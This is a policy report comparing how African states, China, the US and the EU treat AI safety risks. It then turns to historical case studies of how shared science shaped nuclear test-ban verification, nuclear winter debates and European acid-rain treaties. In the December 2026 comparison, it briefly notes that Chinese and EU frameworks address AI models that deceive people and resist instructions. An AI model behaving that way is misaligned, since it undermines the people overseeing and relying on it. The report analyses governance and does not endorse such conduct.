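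All 13 national strategies scored high on development. On safety, two scored high, four medium-high, one medium and six low. Nine countries appear in both sets of documents, so their strategies can be compared with what their leaders and ministries say in public.

| Country | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
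| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

In four of the nine countries, public statements gave safety less weight than the strategy did, and South Africa was the only one where they gave it more. The gap is largest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "Our slumber worries me more than AI". The occasions may explain part of the gap, since a minister addressing investors has little reason to dwell on danger.

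Iluobe and Selvan divide AI safety risks into two kinds. "Proximate" risks come from systems already in use, and include disinformation, bias, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" risks include AI-enabled power in the hands of a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. They found that African governments wrote almost entirely about proximate risks. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks, and Kenya's covers job losses, "data colonialism" and the power of platforms.

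These results fit what African governments wrote before 2025, but they are rough. The 35 public statements come from 11 issuers, so each issuer's grade for them rests on about three documents. Iluobe and Selvan do not report how often two readers agreed on a grade. Their "structural" category also combines loss of control with the concentration of power, which African officials may well see as more urgent. They conclude that structural risks receive no attention, but Kenya's passages on platforms and data colonialism are partly about that kind of risk.

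They argue that poor countries' more urgent problems are only part of the explanation. They note that disinformation and job losses are already happening in Africa, that large technology companies influence which issues governments take up, and that familiar harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. This is plausible for proximate risks. For loss of control, the explanation that fitted Kenya in 2023 still seems better, namely that a national law would remove almost none of the risk. A joint agreement might remove more, but only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

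### The four groups in December 2026

| | Loss of control | Misuse | Ethical harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | In Xi's speech and the Party journal, with agent guidelines and voluntary safeguards in Framework 3.0 | Automated cyberattacks prominent in guidance, with binding rules still mostly on content | Bias and privacy in norms and binding rules, alongside social order |
| United States | Absent from the June order and played down by the president, but perhaps a subject of talks with Xi | Cyberattacks above all, with classified tests and voluntary access to models | "Ideological bias" in federal purchases, and no general AI law |
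| European Union | A risk that developers must assess, with Commission enforcement since August | Same as for loss of control | Bans in force, most high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Global South | On India's list of risks, but rarely in African texts | Disinformation, deepfakes and cybercrime | Bias, privacy and jobs, alongside access to AI |

The wording has converged most on cyberattacks, which the United States, China and the EU all treat as a serious danger of frontier models. China and the EU have also moved closer on loss of control. Framework 3.0 and the European code of practice both mention models that deceive people and resist instructions. According to Bessent, Washington and Beijing now agree that humans should take part in military decisions. On access, China's texts are closer to those of India and the African Union than to those of the United States or the EU.

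The duties still differ widely. Suppose a company releases the same powerful model in all three large markets in December 2026. In the EU, it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, or face a fine. In China, it must label AI-made content and, if its service could sway public opinion, register its algorithm and submit a security assessment, but TC260's advice on runaway agents is optional. In the United States, it can choose whether to offer the government 30 days of early access.

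## 1958 to 1990: rivals measure nuclear explosions together

The United States and China have only begun to discuss guardrails for AI, but the United States and the Soviet Union argued about nuclear tests for more than thirty years. For much of that time, their scientists worked from the same data. The scientists agreed in 1958, split along national lines in 1959, and measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988. The measurements changed policy mainly when both governments already wanted an agreement.

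### What the experts agreed in Geneva

In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from bomb tests in the atmosphere led many people to demand a test ban. Testing underground contains the fallout but makes a test harder to detect, because only the shaking of the ground reliably reaches other countries. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to detect tests before diplomats negotiated a treaty. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political question, but in May 1958 he agreed to technical talks.

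The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries sent scientists, but Scoville describes it in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account released by the CIA, as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier. It had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, meaning it released the same energy as 1,700 tons of TNT.

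Detecting a tremor was easier than showing that it was not an earthquake. The experts relied on the direction the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should drop first at some stations. A network therefore needs many stations around each event, and more to identify smaller explosions.

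*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes three proposals for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT). The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's plan.

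The experts' report, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look just like five-kiloton explosions, so inspectors would have to visit the sites. The Western experts wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet experts wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The conference did not resolve this disagreement.

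### The same data, two conclusions

In October 1958 the United States carried out Hardtack II, a new series of nuclear tests, some of them underground. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, judging by the new recordings, the Geneva network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, rather than 20 to 100, would be impossible to distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion.

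James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The earlier estimate was based on one explosion, so the Americans had good reason to reopen it once they had data from more.

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data, objecting that the Americans had not used the seismometers specified in 1958. Moscow wanted an immediate ban on all tests, and the 1958 report was the technical basis for one. When Soviet scientists finally joined new talks in November 1959, their leader, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the report as a binding document, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

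| Question in 1959 | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Were the American seismometers good enough? | Yes, the best available | No, they distorted the signal |
| How does magnitude M depend on yield Y? | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year above that magnitude | 25,000 | 3,000 |
| Could a large cavity muffle an explosion? | Yes, by a factor of up to 300 | Unproven, and it might even amplify it |

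Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of seismic waves, so one unit means waves ten times larger. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons but diverge for smaller explosions, the ones a cheat would try to hide. At one kiloton they differ by 0.55 units. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this difference was enough to produce very different earthquake counts.

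Part of the gap came from deciding which readings to use. Seismic waves are weak at distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, because a layer deep in the Earth bends them away. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out stations in this "shadow zone" because he considered their readings misleading. Leaving them out raised the average magnitude for one American test from 4.8 to 5.1. The American statistician John Tukey accused him of distorting the numbers. Riznichenko had a physical reason to exclude the stations, but excluding them also gave the answer his government wanted.

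Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to ban tests. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists were insincere or that Washington had told its experts to disagree. The physicist Hans Bethe's conduct is good evidence that the Americans were sincere. He strongly supported a test ban, yet helped present the theory that a cavity could hide a bomb, which made a ban harder to defend.

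Later research showed that the 1958 conference's estimate of 10,000 earthquakes a year above the one-kiloton level was closer to the right answer than either delegation's revision. Richards and Zavales estimated that about 7,500 earthquakes a year have a magnitude of 4 or more, and that a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of 3.92. By the early 1970s, seismologists had also found that they could distinguish almost all earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China from five-kiloton explosions. Romney had expected 100 to 500 a year to be indistinguishable.

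The experts' method of identification was poor because it relied on the first movement of the ground, which is often lost in background noise. A better method compares body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves. An earthquake produces surface waves about six times larger than those from an explosion with equally strong body waves. Seismologists worked this out in the 1960s, too late for the first negotiations.

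### What the dispute did to the 1963 treaty

The two governments slowly narrowed their differences. In February 1960 the United States offered to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. A month later the Soviet Union accepted that threshold, but it also wanted a pause in smaller tests and would not agree to a quota of inspections. By early 1963 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev was offering two or three.

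In the summer of 1963, the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It includes no inspections or international monitoring network, because each country could detect such tests with its own equipment. It covers the kinds of test that the experts had found easiest to monitor, though Western officials still worried about detecting tests in space.

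Richards and Zavales conclude that the perceived weakness of seismology "helped strongly" to prevent a complete ban, and it did give opponents an argument. But by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor explosions as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, and the two powers continued testing underground for decades. If measurement had been the main obstacle, a complete ban should have followed by about 1970. America's military chiefs had supported the 1963 treaty on condition that the country kept up extensive underground testing, which a complete ban would have ended.

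Three of the four signs that evidence has moved a government are clearly present here. The draft treaty that Soviet diplomats introduced in late 1958 relied on the experts' network. The Pentagon increased American government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Both sides kept to the ban on atmospheric tests, even though their military planners had to give up experiments they valued. The experts' work probably shaped which tests the treaty covered, but the demand for a treaty came mostly from fear of fallout and, after October 1962, from the Cuban missile crisis.

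### One recording, two yields

In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kyrgyzstan. They told the Americans it shook the ground as much as a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada would. An American physicist, Albert Latter, refused to believe them without details he could check. The claim was probably right, since both explosions would have a magnitude of about 4.5. The comparison was an early hint that the same explosion sends out stronger waves in some places than in others.

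This became important in 1974, when the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but a seismometer does not record kilotons. Seismologists convert a magnitude m into a yield Y with the formula

m = a + b log Y, so that Y = 10^((m − a) ÷ b)

where the logarithm is to base 10 and the constants a and b depend on the test site. Suppose that stations around the world record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.0. With the Nevada constants, the calculation is (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.57, and 10^2.57 is about 370 kilotons. With the constants for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, it is (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.07, or about 117 kilotons. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a second set of constants, which leads to the same verdicts.

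| Constants from | Site | a | b | Yield at magnitude 6.0 | Under 150 kilotons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Zavales | Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 370 kt | No |
| Richards and Zavales | Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 117 kt | Yes |
| National Academies | Nevada | 3.87 | 0.86 | 300 kt | No |
| National Academies | Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.77 | 103 kt | Yes |

The difference comes from geology. The rock deep under Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the old, cold, solid rock under Semipalatinsk transmits them well. An analyst who applies the Nevada constants to a Soviet test will therefore greatly overestimate its size.

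American seismologists demonstrated this effect in the early 1970s. Evernden and Marsh write in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987) that the US government accepted it only in 1977 and then made too small a correction, subtracting 0.2 from Soviet magnitudes. In the example above, this lowers the estimate from 370 to about 209 kilotons, which still looks like a violation. Evernden and Marsh argue for subtracting 0.45 at Semipalatinsk, which gives about 103 kilotons.

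The Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Congress's own research office, the Office of Technology Assessment, examined the evidence in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). It found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. Roughly the same number of American tests came out above the limit when analysts measured them the same way. Every measurement has random error, so the estimate for a test of exactly 150 kilotons will be too high about half the time. The office concluded that the pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance.

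Some doubt remained about the largest tests. Even with their larger correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five biggest at Semipalatinsk. By their formula, an error of just 0.05 in magnitude would account for the excess over the limit. Evernden had helped discover the geological effect, so he was also defending his own work. But the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also found no evidence of cheating. Its finding carries particular weight because its scientists had little to gain professionally from tighter limits on testing.

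### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site. Scientists from the University of California, San Diego, worked there with Soviet colleagues. The Soviet Union had paused nuclear tests in 1985, so the team began by recording earthquakes and background noise. Soviet engineers later set off chemical explosions of known size to help calibrate seismic readings in the area. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded an explosion of only ten tons.

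The project produced useful data on how well seismic waves travel through Soviet rock, but it did not settle how small a hidden test could be, because seismologists disagreed about whether conditions near the site were typical of the whole country. The project probably mattered more politically. Khrushchev had treated foreign inspectors as spies, and now American scientists were running instruments near the main Soviet test site. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had to give permission first, so the project did not cause that change by itself.

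The Reagan administration wanted measurements from inside the test site. It favoured a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it shortens. In the early phase, the distance R that the shock wave has travelled is roughly

R = 6.29 × Y^(1/3) × (t ÷ Y^(1/3))^0.475

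with R in metres, the time t in thousandths of a second and Y in kilotons. After two thousandths of a second, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion is about 21.0 metres out, and the one from a 200-kiloton explosion about 22.1 metres. An error of one metre in the position of the cable can therefore change the estimate by some 50 kilotons, so surveyors have to measure the hole very precisely.

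The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of two for seismic methods. A reading of 150 kilotons would therefore mean a yield of about 115 to 195 kilotons if it came from CORRTEX, and 75 to 300 if it came from seismic methods. The Office of Technology Assessment answered that seismologists could already reach a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 by combining several kinds of wave, and could match CORRTEX if they calibrated their formula with a few explosions measured on site.

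The two governments tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. On 17 August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Each team placed cables close to the other country's bomb, and the two sides compared seismic recordings. One seismic estimate put the Soviet explosion at about 112 kilotons, under the limit.

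One explosion at each site was a small sample, and the hosts knew that their rivals were watching. The Semipalatinsk result could not directly show whether the Soviet Union had cheated in earlier years. But a known yield at the site helps analysts fix the constant a, and they can then apply the corrected formula to old recordings. A government that had broken the limit would have had good reason to refuse calibration, so the Soviet offer to allow it was evidence of past compliance, as the Office of Technology Assessment notes.

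### Why the Senate ratified in 1990

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group, credits the experiment's success with leading to ratification. This claim has some merit, because the Senate had failed to approve the treaty in 1987 partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet yields, and the experiment dealt with that objection. In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that let each country measure the other's larger tests on site. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence issued *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (1990) on 14 September, and the Senate approved the treaty eleven days later. The vote was 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*.

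The order of events suggests that politics mattered more. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* dates the start of talks on new verification rules to 1987, a year before the experiment. That December, Reagan and Gorbachev also signed a treaty on medium-range missiles that provided for on-site inspections. The two governments had already decided to admit each other's inspectors before the experiment took place. By the time the Senate voted, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and approving a treaty with Moscow carried much less political risk.

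President Carter's experience supports the same view. He sought a complete test ban from 1977 to 1980, when seismology was far better than in 1963. The effort still failed as US-Soviet relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. Without the 1988 experiment, the Senate might well have ratified the threshold treaty, but probably later and with weaker rules for checking compliance.

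The two governments' positions still showed signs of movement after the experiment. Officials changed the text of the agreement to include methods the two sides had tried together, and those methods became legal rights and duties. But the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear explosion in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, and the United States stopped testing in 1992, so neither government had to keep accepting inspectors through another crisis.

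### Nuclear winter: a catastrophe known only from models

Scientists could measure a test explosion, but they could only estimate what a nuclear war would do to the climate. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published *Nuclear Winter* in *Science*. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block most sunlight for weeks. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, average temperatures on land fell from about 13°C to below −15°C. By their calculations, even 100 megatons could have severe effects if the bombs hit cities. In a companion paper, biologists warned that human extinction was possible.

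Estimates of how much smoke the fires would produce, and how long it would stay in the air, were especially uncertain. The share of sunlight that gets through smoke is roughly e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of smoke. If τ is 2, about 14% of the light reaches the ground. With half as much smoke, 37% does, and with a quarter as much, 61%. A moderate error in the smoke estimate could therefore determine whether the calculation predicted a dark winter or only a dimmer summer.

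Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy's computing centre, quickly did their own modelling and also found severe cooling in 1983. Turco and his colleagues had modelled a single column of air, without winds or oceans, whereas the Soviet model covered the whole globe in three dimensions, though coarsely. But the Soviet model was based on an American climate model and used American estimates of the smoke, which was the most uncertain input. The agreement between the two results was therefore weaker evidence than it looked.

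Later American models predicted milder effects, because oceans keep the land warmer and rain washes out some of the smoke. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the most apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low" probability. They still expected cooling that could ruin harvests and starve people far from the fighting. In 1990 "Climate and Smoke", by the same five scientists as the original paper, estimated that a full-scale war in summer would cool land at northern middle latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C, compared with about 30°C or more in the 1983 estimate.

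The range of opinion did not shrink steadily. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov used a modern climate model and again found freezing summers in farming regions after a large nuclear war, because sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it too high for rain to remove. Their results also depended on how much smoke they assumed, and studying peacetime fires cannot fully establish that amount.

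In a March 1985 report that Congress had ordered, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's department accepted that a nuclear war could seriously affect the climate. It stressed the uncertainties and concluded that existing policy was right. It argued that if nuclear war was even worse than people had thought, the country had more reason to deter it with modern weapons and to build defences against missiles. Sagan drew the opposite conclusion and called for arsenals too small to cause a nuclear winter. Both sides could accept the model's results and still disagree about whether more weapons made war less likely.

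Soviet officials and scientists publicised nuclear winter widely, often to argue against American weapons and missile defences, but the Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986. The best evidence that the theory influenced the leadership is a 2000 interview in which Gorbachev said the Soviet and American models had been a great stimulus to act. Robock and Toon have since argued that the research helped end the arms race.

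Gorbachev's statement deserves some weight, since he made the decisions. But he made it more than a decade later, and a former leader has reason to describe his choices as a response to science and morality. He had other strong motives, including the cost of the arms race and the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. The treaty he signed in 1987 removed a class of missiles but left both countries with far more weapons than Sagan thought safe.

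Nuclear winter research did worse on the four signs than the test-ban measurements. An official American text discussed the models at length, and the US government funded more research. But no published change in American or Soviet war plans or arsenals clearly resulted from the models, and no treaty of the period set a limit based on climate effects. The theory may have strengthened Gorbachev's existing wish to disarm, but there is little sign that it changed the mind of anyone in power who wanted to keep the weapons.

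## 1972 to 1992: acid rain and the ozone layer

Unlike nuclear winter, which was a forecast that nobody could check, acid rain was already damaging lakes in Norway and Sweden by the 1960s. Governments argued about whose smoke was responsible, and largely settled the argument with shared measurements. In the 1980s their scientists also assessed the ozone layer together. Both efforts contributed to treaties that cost industry money. But several governments made commitments before scientists had established the cause, and others resisted for years because of the cost.

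### A table of who sent sulphur to whom

Coal and heavy fuel oil contain sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when the fuel burns and turns into acid in the air. Power companies had helped clean up Europe's cities by building chimneys more than 100 metres tall, but the sulphur then travelled further before it came down, and total emissions kept growing.

In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén wrote a newspaper article that linked these emissions to acid rivers and called the pollution "insidious chemical warfare". Much of his rain data came from a network that another Swede, Hans Egnér, had started in 1947 to measure how much fertiliser crops receive from the air. Officials at the OECD, an organisation of rich countries, replied that sulphur dioxide was a local problem that tall chimneys would solve. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues,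 2019), the officials changed their minds only when the Swedish delegate pointed out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

Eleven OECD countries began a joint study in 1972. According to Semb's *Sulphur dioxide*, Spain, Portugal and Italy stayed out because they thought the issue did not concern them. The Norwegian Institute for Air Research coordinated the work, although Norway was one of the countries complaining. *Long-range transport of air pollutants*, the institute's own account, says the idea that one country's industry could pollute another was contentious and researchers had to prove it.

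The scientists listed each country's emissions, measured sulphur in air and rain, and used weather records to calculate where the sulphur came down. In simplified form, the amount D that lands in country j is

D_j = a_1j × E_1 + a_2j × E_2 + … + b_j

where E_1 is what country 1 emits, a_1j is the share of it that lands in country j, and b_j is sulphur from sources the model cannot identify. Suppose a large country emits 2 million tonnes a year and 3% of it, or 60,000 tonnes, lands in a small neighbour. The neighbour's own chimneys add 21,000 tonnes, and all other sources add 39,000. Half of the neighbour's sulphur then comes from the large country, although 97% of the large country's sulphur lands elsewhere. The neighbour can call this the main cause of its dead lakes, and the large country can call it a tiny fraction of its smoke.

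Participants called these tables "blame matrices". Scientists could check the totals against readings from the measuring stations, but the shares came from the model, so a government that disliked its share could still question the calculation. The OECD concluded in a 1977 report that "the air quality in any European country is measurably affected" by its neighbours' emissions. Some officials still doubted the amounts, but most now accepted that pollution crossed borders and that countries had to deal with it together.

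The European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP) then extended the network to the Soviet bloc. *Introduction to the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)* (Tørseth 2012) traces the programme to Egnér's fertiliser measurements and the OECD study. EMEP had modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow, and its tables separated what UNECE (2019), the UN body that hosted the air pollution talks, calls "foreign" and "home-made" pollution. The Swedish institute IVL credits a Soviet initiative and Norwegian pressure with opening those talks, which led to the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979.

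Britain and West Germany opposed limits on emissions, so the Convention set none. Its members promised only to "endeavour to limit" pollution, using the best technology that was "economically feasible". Both governments had taken part in negotiations based on the OECD's findings, but the measurements alone had not persuaded them to pay for cleaner power stations.

### West Germany in 1982

West Germany was among the strongest opponents of sulphur cuts until 1982 and among their strongest supporters afterwards. Sprinz and Wahl found in *Reversing Course* that Scandinavian warnings and requests had no effect on its policy in the 1970s. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt met industry and union leaders in 1975, during a recession, and they agreed to put jobs before new environmental rules. The government responded to doubts about sulphur with more research.

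Damage at home changed this. In 1979 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich and his colleagues published results linking dying forests to sulphur dioxide. The magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on the subject in November 1981. A year later, the federal and state governments estimated in a report that 7.7% of the country's forest was damaged. They named air pollution as a major cause, along with drought, frost and disease, but could not prove it.

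In March 1983 the government's own environmental advisers warned that cutting sulphur might not save the forests, and that a policy justified only as a way to save them would lose credibility if Ulrich's theory proved wrong. They still recommended flue-gas desulphurisation, in which a power station washes most of the sulphur out of its smoke, usually with limestone. Sulphur dioxide also harms people's lungs and eats away stone and iron, so the equipment was worth having even if Ulrich was mistaken. The government made it compulsory in practice for large coal-fired power stations, including existing ones.

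Between 1982 and 1988 a government working group spent about 250 million marks on some 660 research projects. The findings supported the view that air pollution was only one of many factors killing the trees. West Germany had adopted some of Europe's strictest limits partly because of a theory that turned out to be too simple.

The German government was under political pressure to protect the forests, because the Green Party was winning seats in state parliaments and entered the federal parliament in March 1983. Boehmer-Christiansen (1992) adds an industrial motive, since cutting acid emissions also helped to protect nuclear power, through a tacit alliance between the coal and nuclear industries. Once German companies had to pay to cut their emissions, the government also had a commercial reason to want the same rules for their competitors, and it pressed for them in the European Community.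 These motives explain why the government acted quickly on uncertain evidence. But they all depended on voters believing that German forests were dying, and few German voters had been moved by the harm to fish in Sweden.

In 1984 West Germany joined the "30% club", a group of countries that promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993. The club's promise became a binding protocol in 1985. Several communist countries signed, but their emissions fell substantially only when their industries collapsed around 1990.

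### Britain in 1986

Britain did not sign the 1985 protocol. Prevailing winds carried much of Britain's sulphur away, and *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, an article from 1983, reports that British officials did not consider acidification a serious problem at home. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that ran the power stations, had its own scientists studying acidification. Its chairman, Walter Marshall, realised that critics would distrust whatever the board's scientists found.

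In March 1983 Marshall asked the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to supervise an independent five-year study. According to *The rationale, design and management of the Surface Waters Acidification Programme* (1991), the society was to have full control, with no interference from the sponsor once both sides had agreed on the aims. The Norwegian and Swedish academies joined. The CEGB and the state coal company paid £5 million.

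The academies accepted four questions:

1. What besides acidity determines whether fish survive in the lakes of southern Scandinavia?
2. Which features of the surrounding soil and rock keep the water fit for fish?
3. How far is acid from the air damaging those features?
4. How would the water and the fish respond to given cuts in sulphur?

The fourth question mattered most to ministers, because a lake can be acid for reasons that cleaner power stations would not remove.

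On 22 May 1984 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that the link between power stations and the damage blamed on acid rain was "uncertain" (Hansard 1984, the official record). Three days later her chief scientific adviser, Robin Nicholson, briefed her for a private meeting with experts. He predicted in *Presentation on Acid Deposition* (Nicholson 1984) that ministers would come away thinking the lake problem "fairly well understood", the forest problem poorly understood, and desulphurisation "effective but expensive". The slides put the investment at £600 million for a 30% cut by 1995 and £1.4 billion for a 60% cut. Thatcher's public statement was fair about forests, but she expressed more doubt about lakes than her adviser did.

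British data still looked weak two years later. In April 1986 a minister told Parliament that only six of 75 sets of British water measurements gave firm evidence of rising acidity (Hansard (1986)). That month the environment minister, William Waldegrave, estimated that joining the 30% club would require about £300 million of equipment at two power stations (Hansard).

Then Marshall changed his advice. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Environmental Affairs* (2014), a list of declassified files, includes a letter on acid rain that he sent Thatcher on 9 July 1986, before she met Norway's new prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland. It lists "new evidence on acid rain" as a subject of Thatcher's reply. The foundation's *Environmental Affairs* (2016) shows that a cabinet committee was due to discuss acid rain on 10 September. The next day, ministers announced that the CEGB would fit desulphurisation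 equipment to three large power stations, and Thatcher flew to Norway.

A reporter in Oslo asked Thatcher whether political pressure was behind the decision. She said no, and that the evidence of cause and effect had grown. According to the transcript kept by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, she added that the academies' results were due shortly but there was already "a good indication" of them. The programme held its final conference in March 1990, so the decision came about three and a half years before the final results. Interim findings could still have influenced Marshall and, through him, the government.

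Marshall's change of mind is better evidence than Thatcher's explanation of it. He ran the company that would have to install the equipment, so he had little reason to exaggerate the case against the company. Semb calls the joint programme "somewhat superfluous", because a Norwegian study had already documented acid lakes and dying fish by 1980. Much of the programme may have been scientifically superfluous, but British officials had distrusted the Norwegian study, and they could hardly dismiss a programme that the Royal Society supervised and British industry paid for.

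The timing still suggests diplomatic pressure, because Thatcher was about to meet Brundtland and the European Community was negotiating limits on emissions from large power stations. Waldegrave told Parliament that the decision would reduce the sulphur falling on Scandinavia by only 1 to 2% by 1997 (Hansard). Since officials expected it to cut British emissions by about 14%, Britain was probably responsible for about 7 to 14% of Scandinavia's sulphur. The Spectator (1986) put the cost at £600 million and reported that Brundtland was unimpressed.

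Ministers went further after researchers found more damage in Britain itself. In June 1988 the Environment Secretary, Nicholas Ridley, wrote to Thatcher that Norway's lakes had been "a prominent consideration" in 1986 and that the scientific case had since become stronger. Researchers now considered the harm in Scotland, Wales, Cumbria and the South Pennines more serious than they had thought. In the letter, which is in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Acid Rain* (1988), Ridley also wrote that Britain was isolated in the European negotiations and that uncertainty about future rules could reduce what the government received from selling the electricity industry. He estimated that his preferred plan would add about 0.4% to electricity prices. The European directive agreed later that year committed Britain to cutting sulphur emissions from existing large plants by 60% by 2003.

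By 1990 Britain had a cheaper way to comply. At the dinner that closed the academies' programme, Thatcher complained that equipment for one power station, Drax, was costing £600 million, as much as the original estimate for all three stations, and praised gas turbines, which give off almost no sulphur dioxide (Thatcher, in *Speech to Royal Society Dinner (marking end of Surface Water Acidification Programme)*). Britain's newly privatised electricity companies built many of them in the 1990s, mainly because gas was cheap. The switch helped Britain keep its promise, so the promise is a weaker test of how much the government would have paid to keep it.

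### Different cuts for different countries

The 1985 protocol set the same 30% cut for every country, a figure that no one had derived from the needs of lakes or forests. Its successor, which European governments signed in Oslo in 1994, set a different limit for each country. Negotiators based these limits on critical loads, meaning the most pollution that a place can receive without an unacceptable change to its ecosystem. Weathering rock releases calcium and similar substances that neutralise acid, so a lake on limestone can take far more acid than one on granite.

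Each government mapped the critical loads on its own territory, following a manual by Dutch experts. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, combined the maps with EMEP's transport tables and estimates of what cutting sulphur would cost each country. It then used a model to find the cheapest set of cuts that met a chosen environmental target.

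Meeting the critical loads everywhere proved impossible, so the negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap between them and the actual pollution. The target T for a place is

T = D − 0.6 × (D − L)

where D is the sulphur it receives and L is its critical load. A forest that receives 40 units and can tolerate 15 has a gap of 25. Closing 60% of the gap removes 15 units and leaves 25.

The model then calculated which country should cut its emissions. Suppose country A can remove a tonne of sulphur for $500 and 4% of its emissions reach the forest, while country B can remove a tonne for $300 and 1% of its emissions reach the forest. Keeping one tonne off the forest costs $500 ÷ 0.04 = $12,500 in A and $300 ÷ 0.01 = $30,000 in B. The model therefore assigns the cut to A, even though removing a tonne is cheaper in B.

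Countries whose sulphur reached the sensitive soils of northern Europe generally accepted the largest cuts. Germany promised to cut its emissions 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, and Spain promised a 35% cut. Britain agreed to an 80% cut, but only by 2010, according to Hansard's *acid rain*.

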